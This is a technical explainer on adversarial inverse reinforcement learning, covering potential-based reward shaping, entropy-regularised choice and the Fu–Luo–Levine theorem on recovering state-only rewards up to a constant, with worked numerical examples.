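# Recovering rewards up to potential shaping with the AIRL discriminator

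## Reward shaping and reward inference before AIRL (1999–2016)

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a method for inferring a reward function from recordings of an agent's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and proved that, in a restricted class of environments, one component of the trained classifier equals the agent's true reward up to an added constant. The proof draws on older work on potential shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing the best course of action, and on an older model of agents that choose actions at random but choose better ones more often.

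### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (possibly random), a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the environment's dynamics P(s'|s,a), which give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. The dynamics are deterministic if each action in each state has only one possible next state.

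A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The return of a trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a known reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate IRL by noting that people can walk or drive much more easily than they can write a formula that scores walking or driving. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. They also explain that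 a policy describes only what the agent does in its present environment, so the reward is needed to predict what the same agent would do in a different one.

Knowing an optimal policy exactly is not enough to determine the reward. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour.

### The shaping theorem

Practitioners often add rewards to help an agent learn, but these can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned the reward again.

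Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the additions that are free of this problem. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The optimal policies under r̂ are then exactly the optimal policies under r, for any dynamics. The proof is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory of T steps the added terms total

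[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same power of γ. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes as T grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can influence the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore moves by the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. The cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, so it makes no difference whether the transitions are random.

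The theorem's converse is that, when the dynamics are unknown, potential-based shaping is the only addition to the reward guaranteed to preserve the set of optimal policies. Suppose the original reward is zero, so that every policy is optimal, and the added term F is not a potential difference. Then two routes out of some state have different totals of F. In an environment where the agent can choose between those routes, adding F makes one better than the other, so some policies are no longer optimal.

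Potential shaping is the only safe addition to a reward, though multiplying the reward by a positive constant is also harmless, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* notes. More importantly, this converse holds only if the addition must be safe across a whole range of environments. In the original version, any state could follow any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, weakened this assumption considerably, to allow for someone who knows that certain transitions are impossible, say because the environment is a grid without teleportation, but is unsure where the walls are. Shaping by a bounded potential is still the only safe addition, provided that whenever two different states can follow the same state, the possible environments include one in which the agent can choose between them.

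In a single, fully known environment, reward changes other than potential shaping can also preserve the optimal policy. For example, making an already inferior action slightly worse leaves the optimal policy unchanged and need not be a potential difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, which is larger than the set of shaping terms. An observer who sees only optimal actions in one environment can therefore determine less about the reward than the 1999 theorem alone would suggest.

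### Entropy-regularised choice

Much of that extra ambiguity disappears if the agent randomises in a particular way. Suppose that at each step it receives its reward plus the entropy of its own action distribution, H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Let V*(s) be the best expected discounted sum of reward plus entropy from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the corresponding value of taking action a first. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

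Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')]

V*(s) = log Σₐ exp Q*(s,a)

Here E averages over the next state s' drawn from P(s'|s,a), and r(s,a) is likewise an average if the reward depends on s'. The second line comes from a small optimisation problem. In each state the agent picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σₐ q(a)Q*(s,a) + H(q). The solution has q(a) proportional to exp Q*(s,a), and the maximum is the logarithm of the sum. Dividing by that sum gives the policy

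π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a) − V*(s)).

The soft advantage of an action is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). It equals log π*(a|s), so an observer can estimate it by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. It is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1.

Cao and colleagues weight the entropy by λ, which is 1 in the equations above. As λ falls to zero, the agent goes back to always choosing a best action. At any fixed positive λ, every action has positive probability, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities shows how much better one is than the other. With the entropy term, scaling the reward also changes the policy, since doubling the reward makes the agent favor better actions more strongly.

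Economists had already derived the same equations from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent can see and the observer cannot. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that when the shocks follow a suitably centred Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values), this model has the same Q* and the same choice probabilities as the entropy model, so an observer cannot distinguish the two using data on states and actions.

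### Shaping leaves the soft policy unchanged

The telescoping argument carries over to soft-optimal agents, and the Bellman equations also show where the potential goes. Shape the reward to r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) and try Q̂(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s):

V̂(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)) = V*(s) − Φ(s)

r̂(s,a) + γE[V̂(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − Φ(s) = Q̂(s,a)

π̂(a|s) = exp(Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s)) = exp(Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) = π*(a|s)

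In the second line, the reward adds γE[Φ(s')] and the value function subtracts it, so the two terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. Q̂ therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, because each application of its right-hand side multiplies the gap between two candidate solutions by at most γ. Shaping by Φ therefore lowers both Q* and V* by Φ(s), and the policy stays the same under random transitions too.

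A small example illustrates the ambiguity. In state A, an agent can choose "safe", which leads to state B, or "gamble", which leads to B or C with probability 1/2 each. Both actions give zero reward. B and C each have a single action, staying put, with a reward of 0.1 per step in B and 0.3 in C. With γ = 0.9, the values are V*(B) = 1 and V*(C) = 3, so Q*(A,safe) = 0.9 and Q*(A,gamble) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent gambles with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 71%.

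Shaping this reward with Φ(C) = 3 and Φ = 0 elsewhere changes the reward for staying in C to 0.3 + 2.7 − 3 = 0 and the average reward for gambling to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The value of C is now part of the reward for gambling. Q̂(A,gamble) is 1.35 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8, as before, and the agent still gambles 71% of the time. An observer cannot tell whether it gambles to reach C or because gambling itself is rewarded.

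The difference shows once the environment changes. Suppose gambling now always leads to B. Under the true reward, the two actions become equivalent and the agent gambles half the time. Under the shaped reward, which still adds 1.35 for gambling, it gambles 79% of the time. The 1999 theorem still holds, because it covers shaping that adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each transition as it happens, and that bonus disappears when the agent no longer reaches C. Here the bonus persists because it was averaged over the old dynamics and stored as a property of the action. Fu and colleagues make the same point with a deterministic example, and it is their reason for wanting a reward free of shaping.

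### What one environment can reveal

Shaping is also the only ambiguity left in this setting, as long as the reward may depend on both state and action. Cao and colleagues prove it by writing down every reward that fits a given policy. With entropy weight 1, pick any function v of the state and set

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

With this reward, the soft Bellman equations give v as the value function, since log Σₐ π(a|s) exp v(s) = v(s), and π as the optimal policy. Each v gives exactly one reward. The rewards built from v₁ and v₂ differ by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) with Φ = v₂ − v₁, which is a shaping term averaged over the next state.

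Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward is a table of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. With 16 states and 4 actions, the observer has 48 independent numbers for 64 unknowns, and more demonstrations only make the estimates of those 48 more precise.

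Cao and colleagues stated the result explicitly for IRL, but Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities, dynamics and discount factor differ only by a shaping term built from a function of the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces over a finite horizon, where the reward is also undetermined on sets of state-action pairs that the expert has zero probability of visiting. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that identification up to shaping depends on the entropy term, and that other ways of regularising the agent's behaviour do not guarantee it.

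To get further, an observer needs another assumption or more data. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the payoff of one "anchor" action in each state is known. Setting it to zero turns the soft Bellman equation at that action into an equation for V* alone, and the rest of the reward follows. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That holds for behaviour in the original environment, but the gambling example shows what it can cost elsewhere. Anchoring "safe" in A and "stay" in B and C at zero gives a reward of 0.9 for gambling:

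| Reward | Safe in A | Gamble in A | Stay in B | Stay in C | Gambles, original dynamics | Gambles if gambling always leads to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 71% | 50% |
| Shaped with Φ(C) = 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.1 | 0 | 71% | 79% |
| Anchored at zero | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Soft advantage (Φ = V*) | −1.24 | −0.34 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% |

The last row is the case v = 0, where the reward is log π*, the soft advantage. This reward explains the expert's behavior perfectly, even though it contains no information beyond the expert's policy. AIRL tries to split the soft advantage into a reward and a shaping term by using a score of the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

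Observing behavior in a second environment can help identify the reward without guessing an anchor. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, generally determines the reward up to a constant. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also suffice, under a condition on the dynamics.

### Two maximum-entropy models

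IRL researchers built two statistical models on these ideas, with confusingly similar names. Maximum entropy IRL (Ziebart et al., 2008) assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Under deterministic dynamics, each feasible trajectory has probability proportional to exp(return). The natural extension to random transitions multiplies this weight by the trajectory's transition probabilities.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart set out in 2010, selects the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match certain average features of the demonstrations. Causal entropy is the discounted sum of the entropies of the actions, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when it acts. The selected policy is the soft-optimal policy π* above. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the entropy of the transitions, and Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising trajectory entropy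 favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

In the gambling example, the trajectory model gives "safe, then B" a weight of exp(0.9) ≈ 2.46, "gamble, then B" half of that, 1.23, and "gamble, then C" a weight of ½ exp(2.7) ≈ 7.44. It therefore predicts gambling with probability 78% instead of 71%. It also implies that a gamble ends in C 86% of the time, although the true probability is 50%. The model makes transitions that lead to large returns more likely, even though a policy cannot change the transition probabilities.

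Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A shortcut reaches a goal worth 1 half of the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100, while a longer route always reaches the goal. If γ is small enough, the trajectory model predicts that the agent takes the shortcut, even though the longer route always has the higher expected return.

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state the two models coincide. There the soft advantage is r(s,a) + γV*(s') − V*(s) for the one possible s', and the values telescope just as the potentials did:

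Σₜ γᵗ log π*(aₜ|sₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V*(s₀).

At γ = 1 and a finite horizon, the left side is the log-probability of the trajectory under π*, and the right side is its return minus a constant. For γ below 1, Gleave and Toyer state the identity for a "discounted likelihood", in which each action's probability is raised to the power γᵗ. Discounted likelihoods no longer sum to 1 over trajectories, so the match between return and trajectory log-probability is less exact than the usual summary suggests.

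Cao and colleagues interpret the trajectory model differently. They match it factor by factor with a policy and get π(a|s) proportional to exp r(s,a), as if the demonstrator were myopic and cared only about the next reward. This is consistent with the telescoping identity as long as we distinguish r from log π*. An agent that plans ahead for r behaves exactly like a myopic agent whose reward is log π*, and these two rewards differ by shaping.

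The trajectory model is attractive when there is no model of the environment, because its likelihood needs no soft Bellman equations. Fu and colleagues say they start from the 2010 causal framework, but they write down the trajectory-weighted likelihood, with the transition probabilities multiplied in. The two models agree only when the dynamics are deterministic.

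## The move from whole trajectories to single transitions (2016–2017)

Fitting the trajectory model to demonstrations by maximum likelihood requires computing the model's normalising constant Z, the sum of exp(return) over all feasible trajectories, which is infeasible in a large environment. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that training a classifier of a particular form solves the same problem. AIRL modifies their classifier.

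### A classifier over whole trajectories

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data and not from the generator. If the real data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q). In most GANs the generator's density is unknown, so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. In IRL the generator is a policy, and its action probabilities are available. Finn and colleagues therefore put the known q into the formula and learn only p, using the trajectory model:

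D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), with f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

Here τ is a trajectory, π(τ) is its probability under the current policy, R(τ) is its return under the learned reward, and log Z is a single trainable number. The original uses costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. The discriminator is optimal when exp f(τ) = p(τ), whatever the current policy is.

This procedure is equivalent to guided cost learning, an earlier IRL algorithm that estimates Z by importance sampling. Importance sampling draws trajectories from a convenient distribution and weights each one by exp R(τ) divided by its density under that distribution. Finn and colleagues show that the Z that minimises the classification loss is such an estimate, computed from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. At that Z, a gradient step on the classification loss is also a gradient step on the likelihood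 of the demonstrations. The step raises the return of demonstrated trajectories and lowers the return of trajectories that are likely under the current reward. The policy maximises its expected return plus its entropy, which pushes it towards producing trajectories in proportion to exp R(τ), the best distribution for estimating Z.

The estimate of Z has very high variance if the policy rarely produces the trajectories with the largest exp R(τ). Longer trajectories increase the variance because the weights from each step multiply. Suppose the policy picks each of two actions with probability 1/2 at every step, while the reward model implies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weight for one step is then 1.2 or 0.8, with mean 1 and variance 0.04. The product of 100 such weights still has mean 1, but its variance is 1.04¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 50.

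Mixing demonstrations into the samples reduces this problem, but a trajectory classifier still gets only one labelled example per trajectory. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, it gets 50 positive examples, while a classifier of single transitions gets 50,000, although neighbouring transitions are correlated.

The 2016 paper was purely theoretical. Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory classifier under the name GAN-GCL and compared it with AIRL on simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. They also included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses an ordinary discriminator and learns only a policy. The table gives mean returns over five runs.

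| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| AIRL (single transitions) | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Swimmer, GAN-GCL did about as well as random actions, which scored −11.5. Fu and colleagues report that the trajectory classifier easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. These runs used an AIRL reward that could depend on the action and measured imitation in the original environment. They therefore support the switch to single transitions but don't test reward recovery.

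### Scoring one transition at a time

The single-transition classifier comes from the log-odds of the trajectory classifier. The transition probabilities appear in both the expert model and the policy's trajectory distribution, so they cancel, and without discounting the log-odds are a sum over steps:

log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = Σₜ [f(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)] + constant

AIRL keeps one term of the sum and treats it as the log-odds of a classifier for one transition:

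D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

As Kang points out, this is a local surrogate for the trajectory classifier and not its marginal. A true classifier of single transitions would have to account for every time and history that could produce the transition, and so for how often each agent visits the state. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the visit frequencies of the expert and the current policy, and π_E the expert's policy. The best single-transition classifier has log-odds log[d_E(s)π_E(a|s)] − log[d_π(s)π(a|s)]. For the AIRL formula to produce these odds, the score must be

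f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[d_E(s)/d_π(s)].

If the expert visits a state four times as often as the policy does, this adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score of every action there. Unlike the best trajectory score, the best single-transition score therefore depends on the current policy. The extra term disappears only once the policy visits each state as often as the expert does.

Kang justifies the surrogate on the grounds that its gradient has the same form as the maximum causal entropy gradient, except that the current policy's state distribution replaces the one implied by the reward model. The two gradients coincide if the policy is already optimal for the current score and its samples match the model's distribution. The update is therefore an approximation during training.

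### The training loop

AIRL starts from a set of expert trajectories, an untrained policy and an untrained score f. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Label expert transitions 1 and policy transitions 0, and fit D to the labels by logistic regression. Only f changes in this step, because π(a|s) enters the formula as a known number.
3. Assign each policy transition the reward log D − log(1 − D).
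4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Fu and colleagues used soft value iteration for small tabular problems and trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update moves the policy, for the continuous control tasks. They also kept policy samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples. Without these older samples, the learned reward tends to fit only behaviour near the current policy, because later updates overwrite what was learned from earlier policies. This makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on that reward. The derivation assumes that all negative examples come from the current policy, so using older samples is a practical compromise.

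The reward in step 3 simplifies because the two logarithms have the same denominator:

log D = f − log(exp f + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp f + π)

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy. Step 4 is therefore entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward. (In their background section, Fu and colleagues print the policy's reward with the opposite sign. Their algorithm and appendix have it the right way round.)

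Suppose that in some state the expert goes left 80% of the time, while the policy goes left half the time. Suppose also that both visit the state equally often, so that the best score is log π_E:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Score f | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| D while the policy is at 50/50 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Policy's reward at 50/50 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| D once the policy is at 80/20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
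| Policy's reward at 80/20 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is higher for left until the policy matches the expert, and then it is zero for both actions. The score f stays the same throughout.

### The score at the exact optimum

GAN theory implies that the discriminator's smallest achievable loss is as large as possible only when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. In AIRL this means that π = π_E. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so D = 1/2 on every transition that the expert makes. Setting the formula for D to 1/2 gives

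exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), and so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A*(s,a).

The last equality holds because the expert is soft-optimal. GAIL's discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere at its optimum, but its formula does not contain the policy's probabilities, so it retains no usable reward. In AIRL, f must equal log π for the output to be 1/2.

This result requires a score flexible enough to represent log π_E, and it covers only transitions that occur under the expert's policy. Kang also notes that log π_E is not new information. Adversarial training is a way to estimate it in large environments.

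It is less clear what the classifier optimises before it reaches this point. Fu and colleagues claim that AIRL solves the maximum causal entropy IRL problem, but their derivation omits discounting for simplicity. Gleave and Toyer prove a precise version for undiscounted, deterministic MDPs. Their proof requires the score f to already be the soft advantage of some reward r, and π to be the soft-optimal policy for r. Under these conditions, D = 1/2 on the policy's transitions, and the gradient of the classification objective is half the difference between the average of Σₜ∇f on the demonstrations and its average under the policy. The maximum entropy gradient is the same difference with r in place of f, without the factor of 1/2.

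The two agree because f = r + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the soft value function for r. At γ = 1 the values telescope, and if the episode ends in a state of value zero, Σf equals Σr − V(s₀). The starting states have the same distribution on both sides, so V(s₀) cancels from the difference. When γ is below 1, a term −(1 − γ)V(s) remains for every later state, and the cancellation fails. Weighting step t by γᵗ would restore it, but the AIRL loss weights all steps equally.

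An unweighted loss also requires episodes to end in finite time, because otherwise the sum could diverge. Gleave and Toyer add that the loss leaves out the state in which the episode ends, so AIRL cannot learn a reward for that state. They also observe that practitioners routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems, and that f is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training.

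The discounting problem does not affect the result at the exact optimum. If the score is log π_E, its soft value is zero in every state, because log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0. The expert's policy is then the best response for any γ, and D = 1/2 is the best classification. The match with maximum causal entropy IRL matters for whether training reaches this optimum. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Gleave and Toyer prove that it does.

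### Why the advantage transfers badly

As the gambling example showed, the soft advantage reproduces the expert's policy in the original environment but can mislead an agent once the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues call it heavily entangled because it scores each action by what the expert did in the original environment.

Their appendix uses three states, S, A and B, to illustrate the problem. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, with no reward for either. A and B each have one action, which returns to S. Returning from A earns +1 and returning from B earns −1. With γ = 1, the best policy is to take action a, return to S, and repeat forever.

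Now shape this reward with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, and record the result for each state and action. Taking a in S earns 0 + 1 − 0 = +1, and taking b earns 0 − 1 − 0 = −1. Returning from A earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and returning from B earns −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The shaped reward pays the agent on the way out instead of on the way back, and the best policy is the same. Then the two actions swap destinations, so that a leads to B and b leads to A:

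| Total reward for one round trip | Take a, original | Take b, original | Take a, swapped | Take b, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Shaped reward, stored by action | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent keeps taking a. It now passes through B on every trip and loses 1 of true reward each time, when it could have gained 1 by switching to b.

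The soft advantage fails in the same way. At γ = 0.9, the soft Bellman equations give V*(S) ≈ 5.54, V*(A) ≈ 5.99 and V*(B) ≈ 3.99. In S, the advantage of action a is about −0.15 and that of action b is about −1.95, so the expert takes action a 86% of the time. The advantage of returning is zero in both A and B because it is the only action available. An agent trained on these advantages after the swap still takes action a 86% of the time, while an agent trained on the true reward takes it 14% of the time.

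### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues use the term "disentangled" for a reward that transfers across dynamics. A learned reward r' is disentangled with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. For soft-optimal agents, this means the two rewards' Q* functions differ only by a function of the state, as they do after potential shaping.

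Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics considered. The shaped reward in the three-state example is disentangled with respect to the original dynamics alone, but not once the set includes the swapped version. Theorem 5.2 in *Learning Robust Rewards* states that when the true reward is state-only, a reward disentangled under all dynamics must also be state-only. Fu and colleagues support the theorem with the three-state example, in which a reward that depends on the action gives the wrong policy after the swap.

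If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward r'(s,a) that produces the same soft-optimal policy under all dynamics cannot depend on the action. For any state s, we can choose dynamics under which all actions in s have the same consequences. Under the true reward, the soft-optimal agent then picks each action with equal probability. Under r', it picks action a exp(r'(s,a) − r'(s,b)) times as often as action b. The policies therefore match only if r'(s,a) = r'(s,b) for every state and every pair of actions.

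The theorem as printed also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is too strong for them. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s', yet by the shaping theorem it has the same optimal policy as r under all dynamics. If the agent in the example received Φ(s') − Φ(s) for the transition it actually made, taking a after the swap would earn −1, and the agent would switch to b. The theorem's conclusion holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

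### Splitting the score into g and h

A state-only reward is therefore a sensible target, but a state-only score cannot do the classifier's job. At the exact optimum the score has to equal log π_E(a|s), which differs between actions unless the expert chooses uniformly. Fu and colleagues resolve this by giving the score two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The discriminator is D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), as before. The reward term g is meant to capture what the expert values about being in a state, and the shaping term h the rest of the advantage, which is how much the transition improves or worsens the agent's prospects. The score can depend on the action through h(s'), since different actions lead to different next states. After training, the user discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

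For a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s), so g = r and h = V* reproduce it exactly. (For random transitions, Fu and colleagues describe f as only a single-sample estimate of A*.) In the three-state example, the true reward depends only on the state: 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. At γ = 0.9 the split is as follows:

| Transition | g(s) | γh(s') − h(s) | Score f | exp f |
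|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| S to B | 0 | −1.95 | −1.95 | 0.14 |
| A to S | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B to S | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the expert's policy. When the actions swap destinations, g still gives +1 in A and −1 in B, and an agent retrained on g takes b 86% of the time, as it should.

The two-part form alone does not produce this split. Fu and colleagues also allow a version in which the reward term depends on the action, g(s,a). In that version, h = 0 and g = log π_E fit the expert perfectly, and g is again the entangled advantage. Restricting g to the state rules out that solution but can leave others. In the three-state example, raising h(S) and g(S) by 1 and lowering g(A) and g(B) by 0.9 leaves every score in the table unchanged. The true reward is one of many that fit, and they differ by more than a constant. Fu and colleagues exclude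 such cases with their decomposability condition. This example does not satisfy it because, although A and B share the predecessor S, no state leads both to S and to either A or B.

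## The recovery theorem for deterministic dynamics (2017)

In a deterministic environment that satisfies the decomposability condition, the split into g and h is unique apart from one constant. Fu and colleagues prove this as Theorem C.1, in the appendix to their paper, under five assumptions:

- The true reward r(s) is state-only.
- The score has the form f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so g is state-only too.
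- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition.
- Training has reached the exact optimum, so f equals the soft advantage A* on every feasible transition.

The theorem concludes that g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V*(s) + constant. Kang shows how the two constants are related. There is a single number c such that, in every state,

h(s) = V*(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

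Gleave and Toyer add the requirement that γ > 0. At γ = 0, the score is g(s) − h(s), which is the same for every action. An expert with a state-only reward and no concern for the future also has no reason to prefer one action to another, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows the expert's discount factor and that the expert weights entropy by 1. With an entropy weight of λ, log π* is the soft advantage divided by λ, and the same proof gives g = r/λ plus a constant. A user who does not know λ therefore cannot recover the scale of the reward.

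### The decomposability condition

Two states are linked in one step if some state has both as possible next states, and they are linked if a chain of one-step links connects them. The condition requires every pair of states to be linked. To check this, one can draw a graph of all the states, with a line between any two that share a predecessor. The condition holds if the graph is connected.

A link is different from a route. An agent may be able to travel from one state to another even though the two share no predecessor. What matters is that somewhere the agent faces a choice between them. Suppose that in state s one action leads to x and another to y. The reward r(s) and the value V*(s) are the same for both actions, so they cancel from the comparison:

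log π*(to x|s) − log π*(to y|s) = γ[V*(x) − V*(y)]

Each link therefore gives the difference in value between two states, and adding these differences along a chain of links gives the difference between the states at its ends. If such a chain connects every pair of states, the expert's policy determines V* up to a constant, and the reward follows from V*.

### The proof

The main step is a lemma that separates a function of the current state from a function of the next state. Suppose that all states are linked and that two functions satisfy u(s) = v(s') for every feasible transition from s to s'. Then u and v equal the same constant everywhere.

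To prove the lemma, let x and y be any two next states of a state s. Then v(x) = u(s) = v(y), so v has the same value at both ends of every one-step link, and therefore along every chain of links. Since these chains connect all states, v is constant. Every state has at least one next state, so u equals the same constant everywhere.

The equation in the theorem holds only for feasible transitions, but Fu and colleagues word their version of the lemma as if the equation held for all pairs s and s'. If it did, the lemma would need no condition on the dynamics, because one could fix s and let s' range over every state. Gleave and Toyer restate the lemma for feasible transitions only.

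The theorem now takes five steps.

1. The true reward is state-only and each action has one next state s', so the soft Bellman equation gives A*(s,a) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).
2. At the exact optimum f = A*, so on every feasible transition g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).
3. Let δ = g − r be the error in the reward term and Δ = h − V* the error in the shaping term. Rearranging step 2 gives Δ(s) − δ(s) = γΔ(s').
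4. The left side depends only on s and the right side only on s'. By the lemma, γΔ is constant. Since γ is above zero, Δ equals some constant c in every state.
5. Substituting Δ = c into step 3 gives c − δ(s) = γc, so δ(s) = (1 − γ)c in every state.

The leftover constant is a case of potential shaping, with Φ = −c in every state. Adding c to h and (1 − γ)c to g changes no score, so the classification loss is the same for every c. The value of c at the end of training depends on the initial g and h. An extra reward of (1 − γ)c at every step, forever, adds c to the value of every state, so the learned h is exactly the soft value function of the learned g.

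Fu and colleagues remark that adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy. This is true when the agent acts forever. If the new environment ends an episode when the agent reaches a goal, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay, and a negative constant gives it a reason to hurry.

### A two-state example

In an example with two states and γ = 0.5, state X has reward 0 and state Y has reward 1. From either state, one action leads to X and the other to Y. X and Y share a predecessor, so the condition holds.

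Both states offer the same choice, so their values differ only by the current reward. Writing L for the value of the choice, V*(X) = L and V*(Y) = 1 + L, where

L = log[exp(0.5L) + exp(0.5(1 + L))] = 0.5L + log(1 + exp 0.5) = 0.5L + 0.974.

This gives L = 1.948, so V*(X) = 1.948 and V*(Y) = 2.948. From both states the expert moves to Y with probability exp(0.5)/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.622 and to X with probability 0.378. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.474 and −0.974, and the score has to match them:

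| Transition | Score in terms of g and h | log π |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | g(X) − 0.5h(X) | −0.974 |
| X to Y | g(X) + 0.5h(Y) − h(X) | −0.474 |
| Y to X | g(Y) + 0.5h(X) − h(Y) | −0.974 |
| Y to Y | g(Y) − 0.5h(Y) | −0.474 |

Subtracting the "X to X" equation from "X to Y" leaves 0.5[h(Y) − h(X)] = 0.5, so h(Y) = h(X) + 1. Subtracting the two equations for leaving Y gives the same result, so only three of the four equations are independent. The "X to X" equation then gives g(X) = 0.5h(X) − 0.974, and "Y to Y" gives g(Y) = 0.5h(Y) − 0.474 = 0.5h(X) + 0.026. Therefore g(Y) − g(X) is exactly 1 for any value of h(X).

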